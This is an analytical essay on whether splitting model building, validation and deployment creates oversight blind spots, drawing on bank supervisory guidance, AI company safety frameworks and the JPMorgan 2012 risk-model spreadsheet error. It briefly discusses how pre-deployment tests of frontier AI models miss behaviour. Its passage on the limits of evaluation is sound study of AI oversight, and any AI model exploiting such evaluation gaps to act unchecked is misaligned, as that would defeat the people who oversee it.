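# Do divided responsibilities for building, validating and deploying models create oversight blind spots?

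## The three jobs, and what counts as a blind spot between them

At banks and AI companies, a model is a system that turns input data into an estimate, prediction or other output that people rely on. A bank's credit model estimates how likely a borrower is to default. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, produces text and increasingly carries out computer tasks by itself. Organisations that depend on models commonly split the work into three jobs. The builder designs or trains the model, the validator checks it, and the deployer puts it into use and runs it. One team may hold two of these jobs, but large banks tend to keep validators separate from builders so that nobody judges their own work. Frontier AI companies, the few firms that train the most capable models, often do the same.

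A handoff occurs whenever a model, or information about it, passes from one team or organisation to another. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) uses the word differently, to mean the transfer of AI research and review from people to AI agents. Separating the three jobs plainly makes the teams more independent, but it is less clear whether the resulting handoffs allow failures that no team could reasonably have caught. The answer depends on what information each team has.

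### One model's path through a bank

Suppose a bank wants a new model to score its credit card customers. Two recent supervisory texts describe how it should do the work. The Federal Reserve and the other US banking agencies jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2026. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect in May 2027.

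The builder starts with a statement of purpose, historical data and, ideally, advice from the managers who will use the scores. It chooses the method and assumptions, then tests the model on customers and periods left out of the fitting. It hands over the model with documentation that covers setup, data sources, the method's assumptions, where expert judgement was used, and the limits on the model's use. After that, the builder learns how the scores perform on next year's customers only if somebody sends back the results.

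The validator receives the model, the documents and usually the development data. It checks whether the design makes sense and the performance holds up, then writes findings and a recommendation. In the Canadian scheme, a separate approver decides, and may accept a model with known weaknesses if other safeguards compensate for them. Because the validator works from the evidence the builder recorded, it won't know about approaches the builder tried and dropped without a note. It also learns how the model will be used mainly from the statement of purpose.

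Deployment involves at least two groups, technology staff who connect the model to live data and lending staff who act on the scores. They receive an approved model with a list of permitted uses, and they produce lending decisions and monitoring figures. They see the live data every day but seldom see the reasons behind a modelling choice. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that if a bank buys a model from a vendor, its own staff may never see the code, the data or the method.

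OSFI adds one more role, the model owner, who coordinates development, deployment and monitoring. The owner may also be the developer or the user.

### The same path in an AI company

In an AI company, the builders are the research and training teams. They receive data, computing power and a goal, and they produce a trained model and records of the training run. How much those records should contain is still unsettled. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

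Evaluation teams then test a version of the model, chiefly for dangerous capabilities and for whether the safeguards work. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which leadership can approve or reject. The evaluators don't see the long tasks, odd requests and new tools that customers will later bring. OpenAI therefore treats a one-off capability test as a lower bound on what the model may turn out to do.

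Outside validators may see even less. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would assess its models and safeguards on site. Chief executive Sam Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

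OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides deployment into an internal step, where staff use the model under close monitoring, and an external step, where the concern widens to misuse at scale. Product teams receive a model with its safeguards, add instructions and tools, and produce usage records and incident reports. They can see little of what the training data contained or which behaviour the training rewarded.

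The chain often extends to other firms, which build their own products on the model. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of such a system into 32 stages across four layers (data, model, distribution and application) and identifies three handoffs of responsibility at the boundaries between the layers. It also sorts the provisions of the EU's AI Act and two widely used standards by where in the lifecycle they apply. Provisions that generate evidence, such as logging and reporting, cluster in the distribution and application layers, while those that shape the big decisions, such as which data to use and how to align the model, cluster in the data and model layers, where regulators see least. The paper is a synthesis of documents and contains no measurements of companies, so it can show where information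 should pass but not how often it fails to.

### The three lines of defence

Many organisations, especially banks, divide their risk work into three lines of defence. The first line is the operating teams, which deliver the product and manage its risks. Most model builders and deployers work there. The second line is a separate risk function, which supports, monitors and challenges the operating teams. Model validators usually work there. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and answers to the board. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, writes that the scheme began around the turn of the century and became popular after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. He found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version. In its 2020 text, the IIA explained that the lines are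 roles and need not match departments, so one team, or even one person, can have both first-line and second-line duties. The IIA replaced that text on 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. The new text assigns "specialized expertise, support, monitoring, and challenge" to the second line. The risk commentator Norman Marks argues in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that this description is too loose, because it would also fit information security, finance and much of senior management.

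### Positioned to notice

To be able to notice a failure, a single team needs the duty to look for it, the access to see it and the skill to recognise it. If one team has the access and another has the skill, the organisation may miss the failure even though its teams together have everything needed to notice it.

Duty needs a strict definition, because after an accident it is easy to find a sentence in some policy that made somebody responsible. A duty here must be specific enough that a manager could have asked, before anything went wrong, whether the team had done it. "Everyone is responsible for safety" is too vague to count. Access means practical access, so a log that the validators may open but were never told about does not count. Skill is the hardest condition to judge from an organisation chart. Schuett reports a criticism by Arndorfer and Minto that risk functions often lack the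 expertise to challenge what the operating teams do. A team without that expertise can have the right remit and the right data and still approve a faulty model.

The test resembles what bank supervisors call effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the independence, expertise and standing to get a model changed. But the test is about whether anyone sees a fault, and standing doesn't affect that, although it matters for getting the fault fixed.

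That difference separates three ways oversight can fail. An oversight blind spot is a failure that no team was in a position to notice. A missed signal is a failure that a team could have noticed but didn't, through haste, fatigue or bad judgement. An overruled warning is a failure that someone noticed and reported but could not stop. All three look the same from outside, because a bad model went into use and did harm, but they need different remedies. More staff or better training may fix missed signals, while overruled warnings call for giving more authority to the people who raise them. Fixing a blind spot requires changing what a team must look for, what it can see or what it knows.

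Blind spots come in three kinds.

An unassigned check is a necessary check that no team is responsible for. For example, validators may assume that technology staff confirm that the live system computes the same scores as the version the validators tested, while technology staff assume that validation covered this.

In a post-approval change, the model, its settings or its use changes after the check, and nobody repeats the check. OSFI lists events that should prompt a new review, including changes to a model's parameters and significant changes in its data. That list omits changes in what the bank uses the model for, though OSFI includes them among the events that should prompt a new risk rating.

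A combined effect is a failure that occurs only when parts that passed separate checks work together. Imagine a credit model that rates customers as safer when they use a smaller share of their credit limit, and a separate rule that raises the limit by half for customers who look safe. A customer who owes 500 on a limit of 1,000 is using 50% of it. The rule raises the limit to 1,500, and the share falls to 33%. The score improves, so the rule raises the limit again, to 2,250, and the share falls to 22%, although the customer still owes 500. Each part does what its designers intended, and a validator who tested either one alone would pass it. The Federal Reserve's advice that banks assess risk in aggregate, including interactions among models, addresses this kind of problem.

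### An invented example: monthly data, weekly data

A bank builds a model that flags a customer whose card balance has grown by more than 10% since the previous record. The builder and the validator both work with monthly records, and the validator approves the model. Some months later, the data engineers replace the monthly feed with a weekly one, which everybody regards as an improvement.

Suppose a customer is sliding into trouble, with debt growing steadily by 12% a month. Monthly data triggers a flag every time, but weekly data never does, because the debt grows by a little under 3% between records. A solvent customer who buys a plane ticket and pays it off at the end of the month may now trigger a flag because the balance jumped within a single week. Nothing crashes, and the total number of flags might hardly change, so a dashboard that counts them looks normal until defaults start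 to rise, perhaps a year later.

| Team | Duty to look for it | Access to see it | Skill to recognise it | Positioned to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | No: its work ended at approval | No: it holds only the monthly development data | Yes | No |
| Validator | No: its next review is months away and nobody reported a change | No: it holds only the monthly test data | Yes | No |
| Lending staff (deployer) | No: they watch the number of flags and the losses | Yes: they see live balances and flags | No: they do not know that the 10% threshold assumes a month | No |
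| Data engineers (deployer) | No: they make sure the feed arrives complete and on time | Partly: they see the feed but not the model's documents | No | No |

No row has three yeses, so this is a blind spot of the post-approval change type. The table also helps identify a fix. Telling the lending staff to watch for such problems would achieve little, because they would not recognize them. The validator has the skill, but it would need both a duty to re-check after the feed changes and a way to learn of the change.

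Small changes to the story would change the diagnosis. The failure would be a missed signal if the bank's rules had required the engineers to report the new feed, and the validator had received the report with a duty to assess it but left it unread. It would be an overruled warning if the validator had read the report and asked for a halt, but the head of lending had carried on. It would be an unassigned check if the live feed had been weekly from the first day and nobody had been assigned to compare it with the development data.

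These gaps are avoidable. OSFI expects the data used to develop a model to be consistent with the data used in production, so a bank that followed the guideline would have to assign someone to compare them, though it could choose which team. Better documentation would also help, but it could still omit some assumptions. A builder who has only worked with monthly records may not think of "monthly" as an assumption, and so may never write it down.

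### The argument in premises

The case for expecting blind spots between teams runs as follows.

1. Separating the jobs divides information about the model among teams.
2. Each team looks for failures only within its own remit.
3. Some failures appear only across remits.
4. Nobody holds the duty to look at the whole.
5. So some failures go unnoticed.

Separating responsibilities often divides information in practice, though an organisation can prevent this if it makes the effort. Schuett cites Zhivitskaya's observation that staff in a risk function may not realise they see only what the operating teams choose to show them. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes organisations in which lessons from past problems pass between teams inconsistently, if at all. The best evidence that separation divides information would be an incident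 in which one team held a fact that would have exposed the fault to another. Evidence against it would be organisations whose teams have separate authority but read the same logs, code and test results. The IIA wants internal audit to work this way, with auditors who are independent of management but have unfettered access to its people and data.

**Do teams look only within their remits?** As worded, this claim is too strong, since people do sometimes inspect a neighbour's work and speak up. The argument can survive with "mostly" in place of "only", but its conclusion is then weaker. Interviews or incident records would support the claim if they showed staff noticing something odd and assuming that another team was dealing with it. Records of staff regularly catching faults outside their own area would count against it. Remits can also overlap. Davies and Zhivitskaya, whom Schuett quotes,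 describe a common complaint about the three lines as "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". If they are right, giving two teams the same check may make each of them less careful, so assigning an unassigned check to both could lead to missed signals.

The credit-limit loop shows that some failures can appear only across different groups' responsibilities, but how much they matter in real systems is an open question. Batzolis and colleagues point to quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. A model can seem harmless at full precision and behave differently once it is quantized. If one company tests the full model and another shrinks it, neither has tested the version customers use.

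OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a less clear-cut case. During limited use by OpenAI's own staff, a model trained for long tasks failed in new ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the company paused access. Divided responsibilities may have created this blind spot, but a simpler explanation is that the tests were too narrow, and the company did go on to build new ones from what it had learned. A fair way to decide such cases is to ask whether any single team could have found the fault by working better with the material it already had. If the answer is nearly always yes, the division of responsibilities may still create blind spots, but it hardly matters, and the money should go into better validation.

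The claim that nobody holds the duty for the whole is the part of the argument most open to attack, because many organisations can name someone who does. A bank has a model owner, a chief risk officer and a board, and OpenAI has its cross-functional Safety Advisory Group. But the duty alone is not enough. A board is responsible for everything, yet it learns most of what it knows from reports that other people write. The premise is therefore stronger as a claim that nobody is *positioned* to notice failures of the whole, which an organisation chart cannot settle. To refute it, an organisation would need to name a person or team with the duty, direct access to every stage and enough skill to use that access, preferably with a record of faults found.

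Survey evidence gives the premise weak support. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals on "integrated assurance", which means coordinating the work of the various checking functions. About 60% of organisations had not started or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature programme. The support is weak because an organisation without a programme may still have a capable person who oversees the whole, and a programme may consist of little more than shared reports.

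The conclusion doesn't quite follow as stated, because people sometimes notice faults by luck. A customer's complaint or an engineer's curiosity about a chart can reveal a fault that nobody had the job of finding. The premises support the more modest conclusion that certain failures will tend to stay hidden until chance or harm reveals them.

Blind spots can exist in a divided organisation without the division having created them. A single team that built, checked and ran the credit model would probably have caught the switch to weekly data, since the people who changed the feed would have known what the threshold assumed. But the same team might have made an earlier mistake, such as fitting the model to years in which hardly anyone defaulted, and never questioned it. Independent validators are there to find that kind of error. The Federal Reserve now takes the view that the quality of validation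 depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how a bank arranges its risk function. Testing whether division creates blind spots therefore requires comparing the errors a divided organisation missed that an undivided one would have caught with the errors that the division caught.

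## Why bank rules separate validators from builders

The people who build a model usually want it approved. Their bonuses and next projects may depend on approval, whereas the losses from a bad model come later and fall on the whole bank. This can bias even honest builders. Building a model takes dozens of judgement calls, such as which years of data to keep and which odd records to drop, and someone who hopes for a particular answer will tend to settle the close calls in its favour.

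Suppose a builder tries 20 versions of a model, none with any predictive power, and tests each on data held back from the fitting. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The builder then hands over a version that passed, along with its genuine test result. A validator can expose the fluke by asking how many versions the builder tried, or by testing the model on data the builder never had. The builder could run similar checks, but has little incentive to do so a week before launch.

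Shared assumptions would remain a problem even if approval brought builders no reward. Suppose a builder's tests catch 80 of every 100 faults. A second reviewer who is equally good, but whose oversights are unrelated to the builder's, would catch 16 of the remaining 20 and leave 4. If the builder does the second review, most of the 20 will probably survive, because the builder's way of thinking hid them the first time. A second check is therefore worth more when the reviewer thinks differently from the builder. Real validators fall between these two cases, since they often learned the same methods as the builders and start from the builders' own account of the model.

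Deadlines make both problems worse. A builder who finds a possible flaw in the final week before launch must weigh a definite delay against a harm that may never happen. That choice is easier for a validator who has no launch date to meet.

### Effective challenge

In April 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote this reasoning into guidance that bankers know as SR 11-7. In its covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the Federal Reserve named effective challenge as the guiding principle and tied it to incentives, competence and influence. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted the text with technical changes in 2017, as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

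Incentives are on the list because a validator who loses by finding faults will find fewer of them. The agencies thought that separation from development strengthened the incentive to challenge, and they wanted banks to tie validators' pay and appraisals to the quality of their reviews. Competence meant modelling skill and familiarity with the business that uses the model. Influence meant the power to get a finding acted on, through formal authority, rank and support from senior managers. As a sign of influence, the FDIC suggested looking for a record of models that the bank had changed because of validation.

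The list omits access to information. A validator could have the right incentives, skill and rank and still never learn that a data feed had changed from monthly to weekly. The agencies dealt with access elsewhere, by making the model owner responsible for promptly identifying changed models and giving validators the information they need. Validators therefore rely on someone whose business unit benefits from the model, which is a weak point in an otherwise careful design.

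The Federal Reserve said in 2011 that validators generally have no responsibility for building or using the model, and no stake in whether it is judged valid. Builders and users could still do some of the validation work if an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own. For example, a builder might run a thousand tests in an afternoon on a system that would take a validator weeks to set up, and the validator would then decide whether those were the right tests. The FDIC text describes independence as a way to align incentives, not an end in itself. Separate reporting lines could support independence, but examiners were to judge it by "actions and outcomes".

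The agencies were wary of users as well as builders. Managers who depend on a model may challenge it hard, but mostly over the parts that affect their own results. Users also object less when an error works in their favour. If a trading desk's limit depends on a risk model, the traders will quickly query a risk estimate that is too high but may accept one that is too low. The FDIC warned that some users take good results as evidence that the model is sound.

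### The 2026 revision

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The new guidance emphasises rigour over organisational structure, but the Federal Reserve kept the principle of effective challenge, including enough independence to stay objective. The agencies dropped the default that validators generally neither build nor use the model, along with the explanation of why users make poor critics. They instead encourage "constructive engagement" between users and builders.

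Whether this is an improvement depends on how well supervisors can judge rigour without relying on a bank's reporting structure. An examiner can check reporting lines in minutes, but judging the rigour of a validation requires a close review of the work, and the outcomes that would confirm that judgment may take years to appear. Separation also protects rigour when pressure is greatest, such as when a validator finds a problem just before a launch. But a fully separate validation team can still approve models it doesn't understand, and the agencies are right to give a bank no credit for separation in that case. For a bank whose capable validators report to the person who wants the model approved, however, the new text contains only a general reminder about conflicts of interest.

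SR 26-2 also gives banks more flexibility to meet deadlines. A bank may use a model before validation is complete if, for example, it has an urgent business need. The Federal Reserve expects the bank to pay closer attention to the model's limitations, inform the people concerned and decide on controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. SR 11-7 also allowed exceptions when a lack of data made full validation impossible, and it let control staff temporarily waive the normal procedure. But the FDIC text subjects those waivers to safeguards, such as a timetable for finishing the validation. SR 26-2 mentions no timetable, so a temporary exception can last as long as the bank considers the business need urgent.

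Banks also face less pressure to comply. Departing from SR 26-2 will not in itself draw supervisory criticism, although the agencies may still act on legal violations or unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management. Examiners had long treated the 2011 text as if it were law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A bank that already has a separate validation team may well keep it, but its validators have lost one argument they could use with a head of lending who wants to move faster.

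The revision also narrows the guidance's scope. The Federal Reserve's definition of a model now excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. In the credit-limit loop, where a score and a rule together push a customer's limit upwards, the scoring model would count as a model, but the rule that raises the limit by half probably would not. A bank that looked only for interactions among "models" could therefore miss the combined effect. The agencies say a bank's own governance should cover tools outside the guidance, but they leave the bank to work out how.

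The agencies also excluded generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) as too new and fast-changing. SR 26-2 still covers other AI models, such as a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language-model agent that gathers the documents and recommends a decision. Bankers will have to sort out many of the resulting concerns themselves, according to American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The OCC said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI.

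The OCC filled part of the gap in November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The title is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The OCC suggests that uses with more serious consequences may warrant more independent validation, and that technical sophistication is a poor guide to risk. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. However, the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It gives examiners factors to consider but does not specify who at a bank must validate what.

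### The British approach

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, puts more weight on structure. Its guidance, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA recognises several ways to keep validators impartial, including separate incentives and an outside review of test results, but it expects these banks to demonstrate independence through reporting lines that separate validators from developers and owners.

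The PRA also expects a bank to make a senior manager accountable for the whole framework, including the independence of validation. That manager is responsible for every stage of a model's life but is unlikely to notice a wrong line of code in one of several hundred models.

SS1/23 is firmer than SR 26-2 on two of the cases above. The PRA expects banks to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex fixed rules that materially affect business decisions, though the rule in the credit-limit loop might be too simple to qualify. It also asks for new tests when a model that recalibrates itself has changed materially over time. A process built around change requests would miss these post-approval changes because no one decides to make them.

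The PRA has not exempted generative AI from the principles in SS1/23. Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods, senior officials at the Bank of England, told the Chancellor that the principles were neutral about technology but "deliberately included factors relevant to the use of AI models". Breeden and Woods planned to build on the principles in 2026. The PRA (2025) had already discussed with 21 firms how to apply them to AI and machine learning. However, the PRA clarified in its *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) that a bank need not meet the expectations in SS1/23 to get approval for an internal model, and has 12 months to comply after first receiving permission.

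| | SR 11-7 (US, 2011) | SR 26-2 (US, 2026) | SS1/23 (UK, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who validates | Generally people who neither build nor use the model | People independent enough to stay objective | A function with its own reporting line |
| Review after approval | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model | Frequency depends on the model's risk tier |
| Spreadsheets | Covered, with a warning about those that users build | Simple arithmetic excluded | Covered by checks on user-built applications |
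| Generative AI | Not addressed | Excluded | No exemption |
| Check on the running code | Named, but no team assigned | Not named | Named, and shared by users, owners and validators |

### Who checks the running model?

The last row bears most directly on blind spots. A model's running implementation is the code, data feeds and settings that produce the figures staff act on. It can differ from the version the validators studied even if the design is flawless, for instance because a programmer misreads a formula while copying it into the bank's systems. SR 11-7 divides validation into three elements, and who would catch such a mistake depends on the element.

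The first element, conceptual soundness, is a review of the design. The validator reads the documentation, questions the assumptions and the choice of variables, checks that the development data resemble the bank's customers and compares the method with alternatives. The FDIC also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly to see whether the outputs move by a reasonable amount. Changing several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions. The validator can do all of this on the builder's copy of the model, before the live version exists, so this stage doesn't require anyone to check the running implementation. Even if a validator rebuilt the model from its documents and got identical results, that would show that the documents are accurate but prove nothing about the live code.

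Ongoing monitoring, the second element, begins when the bank starts using the model in practice. Here the agencies did call for a check on the running implementation, which they called process verification. According to the FDIC, it should confirm that data inputs remain accurate, complete and consistent with the model's design. The bank should also strictly control the code, so that only approved people can change it and every change is recorded. The agencies warned that spreadsheets users build for themselves are especially prone to error. JPMorgan's 2012 losses, which involved a risk model run on spreadsheets, soon confirmed that concern.

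The supervisors did not say which team should carry out process verification, though several have related duties. The model owner must ensure that the bank implements the model properly, control staff manage the validation process, and internal audit assesses the supporting systems and tests whether people follow the procedures for updates. But an owner in a lending department may be unable to read the code, and auditors mostly examine whether others have done their checks. A programmer who understands the model or a validator with access to the production system would be best able to compare the live code with the approved design, but SR 11-7 does not explicitly give either of them the job. It does tell banks to assign responsibilities in their own policies, so a bank could close this gap by doing so carefully, but would leave the check unassigned if it copied the supervisors' wording.

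Two other parts of monitoring might catch an implementation error indirectly. Benchmarking compares the model's inputs and outputs with those from another model or data source, so a large discrepancy can prompt someone to check the code. Override analysis examines cases where staff rejected the model's output. If experienced lenders keep overruling a score, something is probably wrong, although reviewers can't tell from the overrides alone whether the fault is in the theory or in a mistyped formula.

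The third element, outcomes analysis, compares the model's predictions with what happened. Its main tool is back-testing, which uses data from a period the builder left out of development. Back-testing checks the running implementation only if the analyst uses the figures the live system produced at the time, because a coding error will then show up as poor predictions. If the analyst instead runs old data through a clean copy of the model, the copy may perform well while the live version keeps making mistakes.

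Even with live figures, a back-test catches large errors much more reliably than small ones. For example, a model might estimate the daily loss that a trading desk should exceed on only 1% of days. If the model is correct, the desk should exceed that loss on about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. If a coding error halves the estimate, and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed it on about 12% of days, or 31 days a year, which anyone who checks will notice. If the error lowers the estimate by only 10%, the expected number of such days is 4.5. Even a correct model would produce five or more in roughly one year out of nine, so an analyst could easily attribute the result to bad luck.

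With credit models, defaults also take months or years to appear, so the FDIC recommends early-warning measures that start soon after launch. These would help with the weekly data feed only if someone chose a measure that the change affected. The total number of flags, for example, hardly moved.

The Federal Reserve kept all three elements in 2026 but no longer lists process verification among them. Monitoring now focuses on whether the model performs as expected when products, clients or markets change. This still gives a bank grounds to investigate bad results, but does not specifically prompt it to compare the live code with the approved design. Banks' ordinary software controls cover much of this work, so the omission need not create a gap. But software testers usually check that code meets its specification, and the specification in the weekly-data case did not mention months.

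In Britain the duty is much clearer. The PRA treats process verification as one of the three parts of validation, alongside independent review and performance monitoring. It says a bank should verify the inputs, the code, the integration of systems and the final reports. It makes users, owners and validators share the responsibility. Each group has a reason to take part, because users see the live results, owners answer for performance and validators know the design. The list leaves out the technology staff who run the code. Sharing the responsibility also revives the worry that no one may take it. A bank can guard against this by naming one person for each check, and the PRA expects firms to document who does what at every stage of a model's life.

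### How strong is the evidence?

The case for separating validators from builders rests mainly on reasoning about incentives and on supervisors' experience. Direct evidence is scarce, and most of it concerns the three lines of defence as a whole or internal audit alone. Schuett, who proposes the three lines scheme for AI companies, cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in which 75% said their organisation followed it. In a 2021 survey he cites of 415 heads of audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, the figure was 88% overall and 96% among financial institutions. Such wide adoption makes the scheme harder to evaluate, because few comparable banks operate without it.

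The study closest to a controlled comparison in Schuett's review is by Carcello and colleagues, who surveyed audit heads at 37 multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited ones in the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. Comparing units within one company removes many differences between firms, but the sample is small, perceived risk may fall simply because an audit is reassuring, and the study covers internal audit rather than model validation. Other work in the review links internal audit to stronger controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud, but it also provides little evidence about models.

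In a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi found that those that followed first-line and second-line practices more closely tended to have better financial results. But profitable companies may just be able to afford more risk staff. A good year's profit is also weak evidence of safety, because a bank that takes too much risk can look very profitable before a crisis.

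Evidence about coordination between the lines is weaker still, and consists largely of criticism and anecdote. Besides the complaint that risk staff may see only what operating teams choose to show them, Schuett reports two objections. Arndorfer and Minto argue that second-line teams have often been too close to the profit-seekers they are meant to challenge, and have adopted their appetite for risk. Zhivitskaya records the complaint that extra layers of oversight cost too much and slow the business down. Moving validators further from the teams they check would help with the first problem, but would probably add cost and delay and make it harder for validators to get information. None of these sources measures how often that trade-off goes wrong.

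Serious failures at banks with three lines of defence don't settle the question either because, as Schuett notes, poor implementation could explain them as well as a flaw in the scheme could. He suggests that better studies are missing because researchers can't randomly assign organisational structures to companies, and because the scheme is so flexible that two firms claiming to follow it may have little in common.

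SR 26-2 could make a better study possible. Some US banks may now loosen the separation between their builders and validators while others keep it, and British banks must still show separate reporting lines. Supervisors could compare how many serious model errors are found after approval in each group, and by whom. The comparison would be imperfect because banks would choose their own structure, but it would at least measure the right outcome. It would still miss any fault that nobody was responsible for finding, until the fault caused a loss large enough to prompt an investigation.

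## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model: approved by one team, run by another, tested in use by none

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts that work much like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. Investigators then found that a risk model contained an error that nobody at the bank had been responsible for finding. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The subcommittee's staff gathered nearly 90,000 documents, but four former employees in London, including the main traders, declined to speak to them.

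The faulty model calculated value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence. If a bank's one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, the bank can expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in 20.

The losses arose in the Chief Investment Office, which invested about $350 billion of deposits the bank had not lent out. A team in London traded the credit derivatives. During 2011 the team's portfolio grew from $4 billion to $51 billion, measured by the net amount of debt the contracts covered.

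### A new model in the middle of a breach

In December 2011, senior managers told the unit to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a measure that helps determine how much capital a bank must hold. Banks usually do this by getting rid of risky positions. Javier Martin-Artajo, who supervised the traders, proposed a reduction of $13 billion by the end of March, of which $7 billion would come from changing the models that measured risk. He expected the change to the VaR model to contribute only $0.5 billion.

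Patrick Hagan, the unit's senior quantitative analyst, built the new VaR model and reported to Martin-Artajo. He was an experienced mathematician but had never designed a VaR model. He told the Senate subcommittee that he produced this one in about two months, by adapting another model he was working on, and that he felt rushed. He had a reasonable argument for replacing the old model. With an accurate model, the bank could expect to lose more than its VaR on 12 or 13 days a year, but Hagan said this had not happened once in the previous year, which suggested that the old model overstated the risk.

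The Model Review Group, part of the bank's central risk division, validated the new model. During its review, while the old model was still in use, the unit exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million on 16 January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days. On 23 January Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and John Hogan, the chief risk officer, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. The email asking for their approval included a forecast that the new model would cut the unit's VaR by 44%. The unit's own limit also rose temporarily to $105 million.

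The reviewers found operational and mathematical problems in the model and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set deadlines. They approved the model on 30 January. For the positions held on 27 January, the old model calculated the unit's VaR as $132 million and the new one as $66 million.

Staff had recommended lowering the unit's VaR limit to $70 million at the same time. Managers left it at $95 million because they were already reviewing all the unit's limits. The traders then roughly tripled the portfolio, to $157 billion by the end of March, without breaching the limit again. On 23 March, Ina Drew, who headed the unit, ordered them to stop trading. By 6 April the unit's VaR was $68 million under the new model and would have been $192 million under the old one. The bank withdrew the new model on 10 May.

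Throughout this period Hagan also ran the model. He had never received enough money to build a database, so each trading day he entered data by hand into spreadsheets, which often took hours. He told the investigators that he didn't discover the resulting faults until April or May.

### Dividing by the sum

One of those spreadsheets contained the error that later made the case famous. To measure how much a rate had moved, Hagan meant to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide by their average. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead, according to a passage from the bank's investigation that Hern (2013) quotes.

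If a rate rises from 4% to 6%, the change is 2 points. The formula should have divided that change by the average of the two rates, 5, which gives 40%. Instead it divided by their sum, 10, which gives 20%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change.

An error this regular is hard to spot, because increases in rates still appeared as increases and volatile days still looked more volatile than quiet ones. Anyone who worked through a single pair of rates by hand would have found the mistake in a minute, but doing so required having the spreadsheet open and a reason to doubt it. Reading a description of the method would not have helped, because the method Hagan intended was sound.

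Back-testing might also have exposed the problem. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses should have exceeded a 95% VaR set at half its correct level on about eight of the roughly 40 trading days in February and March, compared with two for a correct model. But the traders were also hiding losses by valuing their positions at flattering prices. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, while mid-market prices would have put the losses at $593 million. A badly wrong model could have passed a back-test that used the reported figures.

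### Which failures were blind spots?

JPMorgan published its internal task force's findings in January 2013. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, was sceptical of the review, pointing out that the task force's views on Dimon matched Dimon's own earlier conclusions. The findings about the model are easier to trust because they embarrass the bank's own control staff and fit the emails that Senate investigators obtained. Still, senior managers might be more comfortable discussing a broken spreadsheet than the limit breaches they had tolerated.

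JPMorgan's policy did not require the Model Review Group or any other unit to test and monitor an approved model's implementation, according to a finding reproduced in the Catalogue of Catastrophe's *J.P. Morgan Chase & Co*. The policy was based on the presumption that each business had a "robust operational and risk infrastructure" like that of the bank's client-facing businesses. The Chief Investment Office, which traded on the bank's own behalf, had no such infrastructure. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale D* (Metrick, 2019) reports that senior managers had also paid less attention to the office's risk practices than to those of the client-facing businesses.

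The formula error can now be put to the test of duty, access and skill.

| Team | Duty to test the live spreadsheets | Access to them | Skill to recognise the error | Positioned to notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagan (builder and deployer) | No: bank policy did not require it | Yes: he filled them in every trading day | Yes | No |
| Model Review Group (validator) | No: bank policy did not require it | Partly: it knew about the spreadsheets and received the unit's test results | Yes | No |
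| The unit's risk managers | No: bank policy did not require it | Probably: they worked in the same unit | Uneven: the bank found that some lacked the necessary skills | No |

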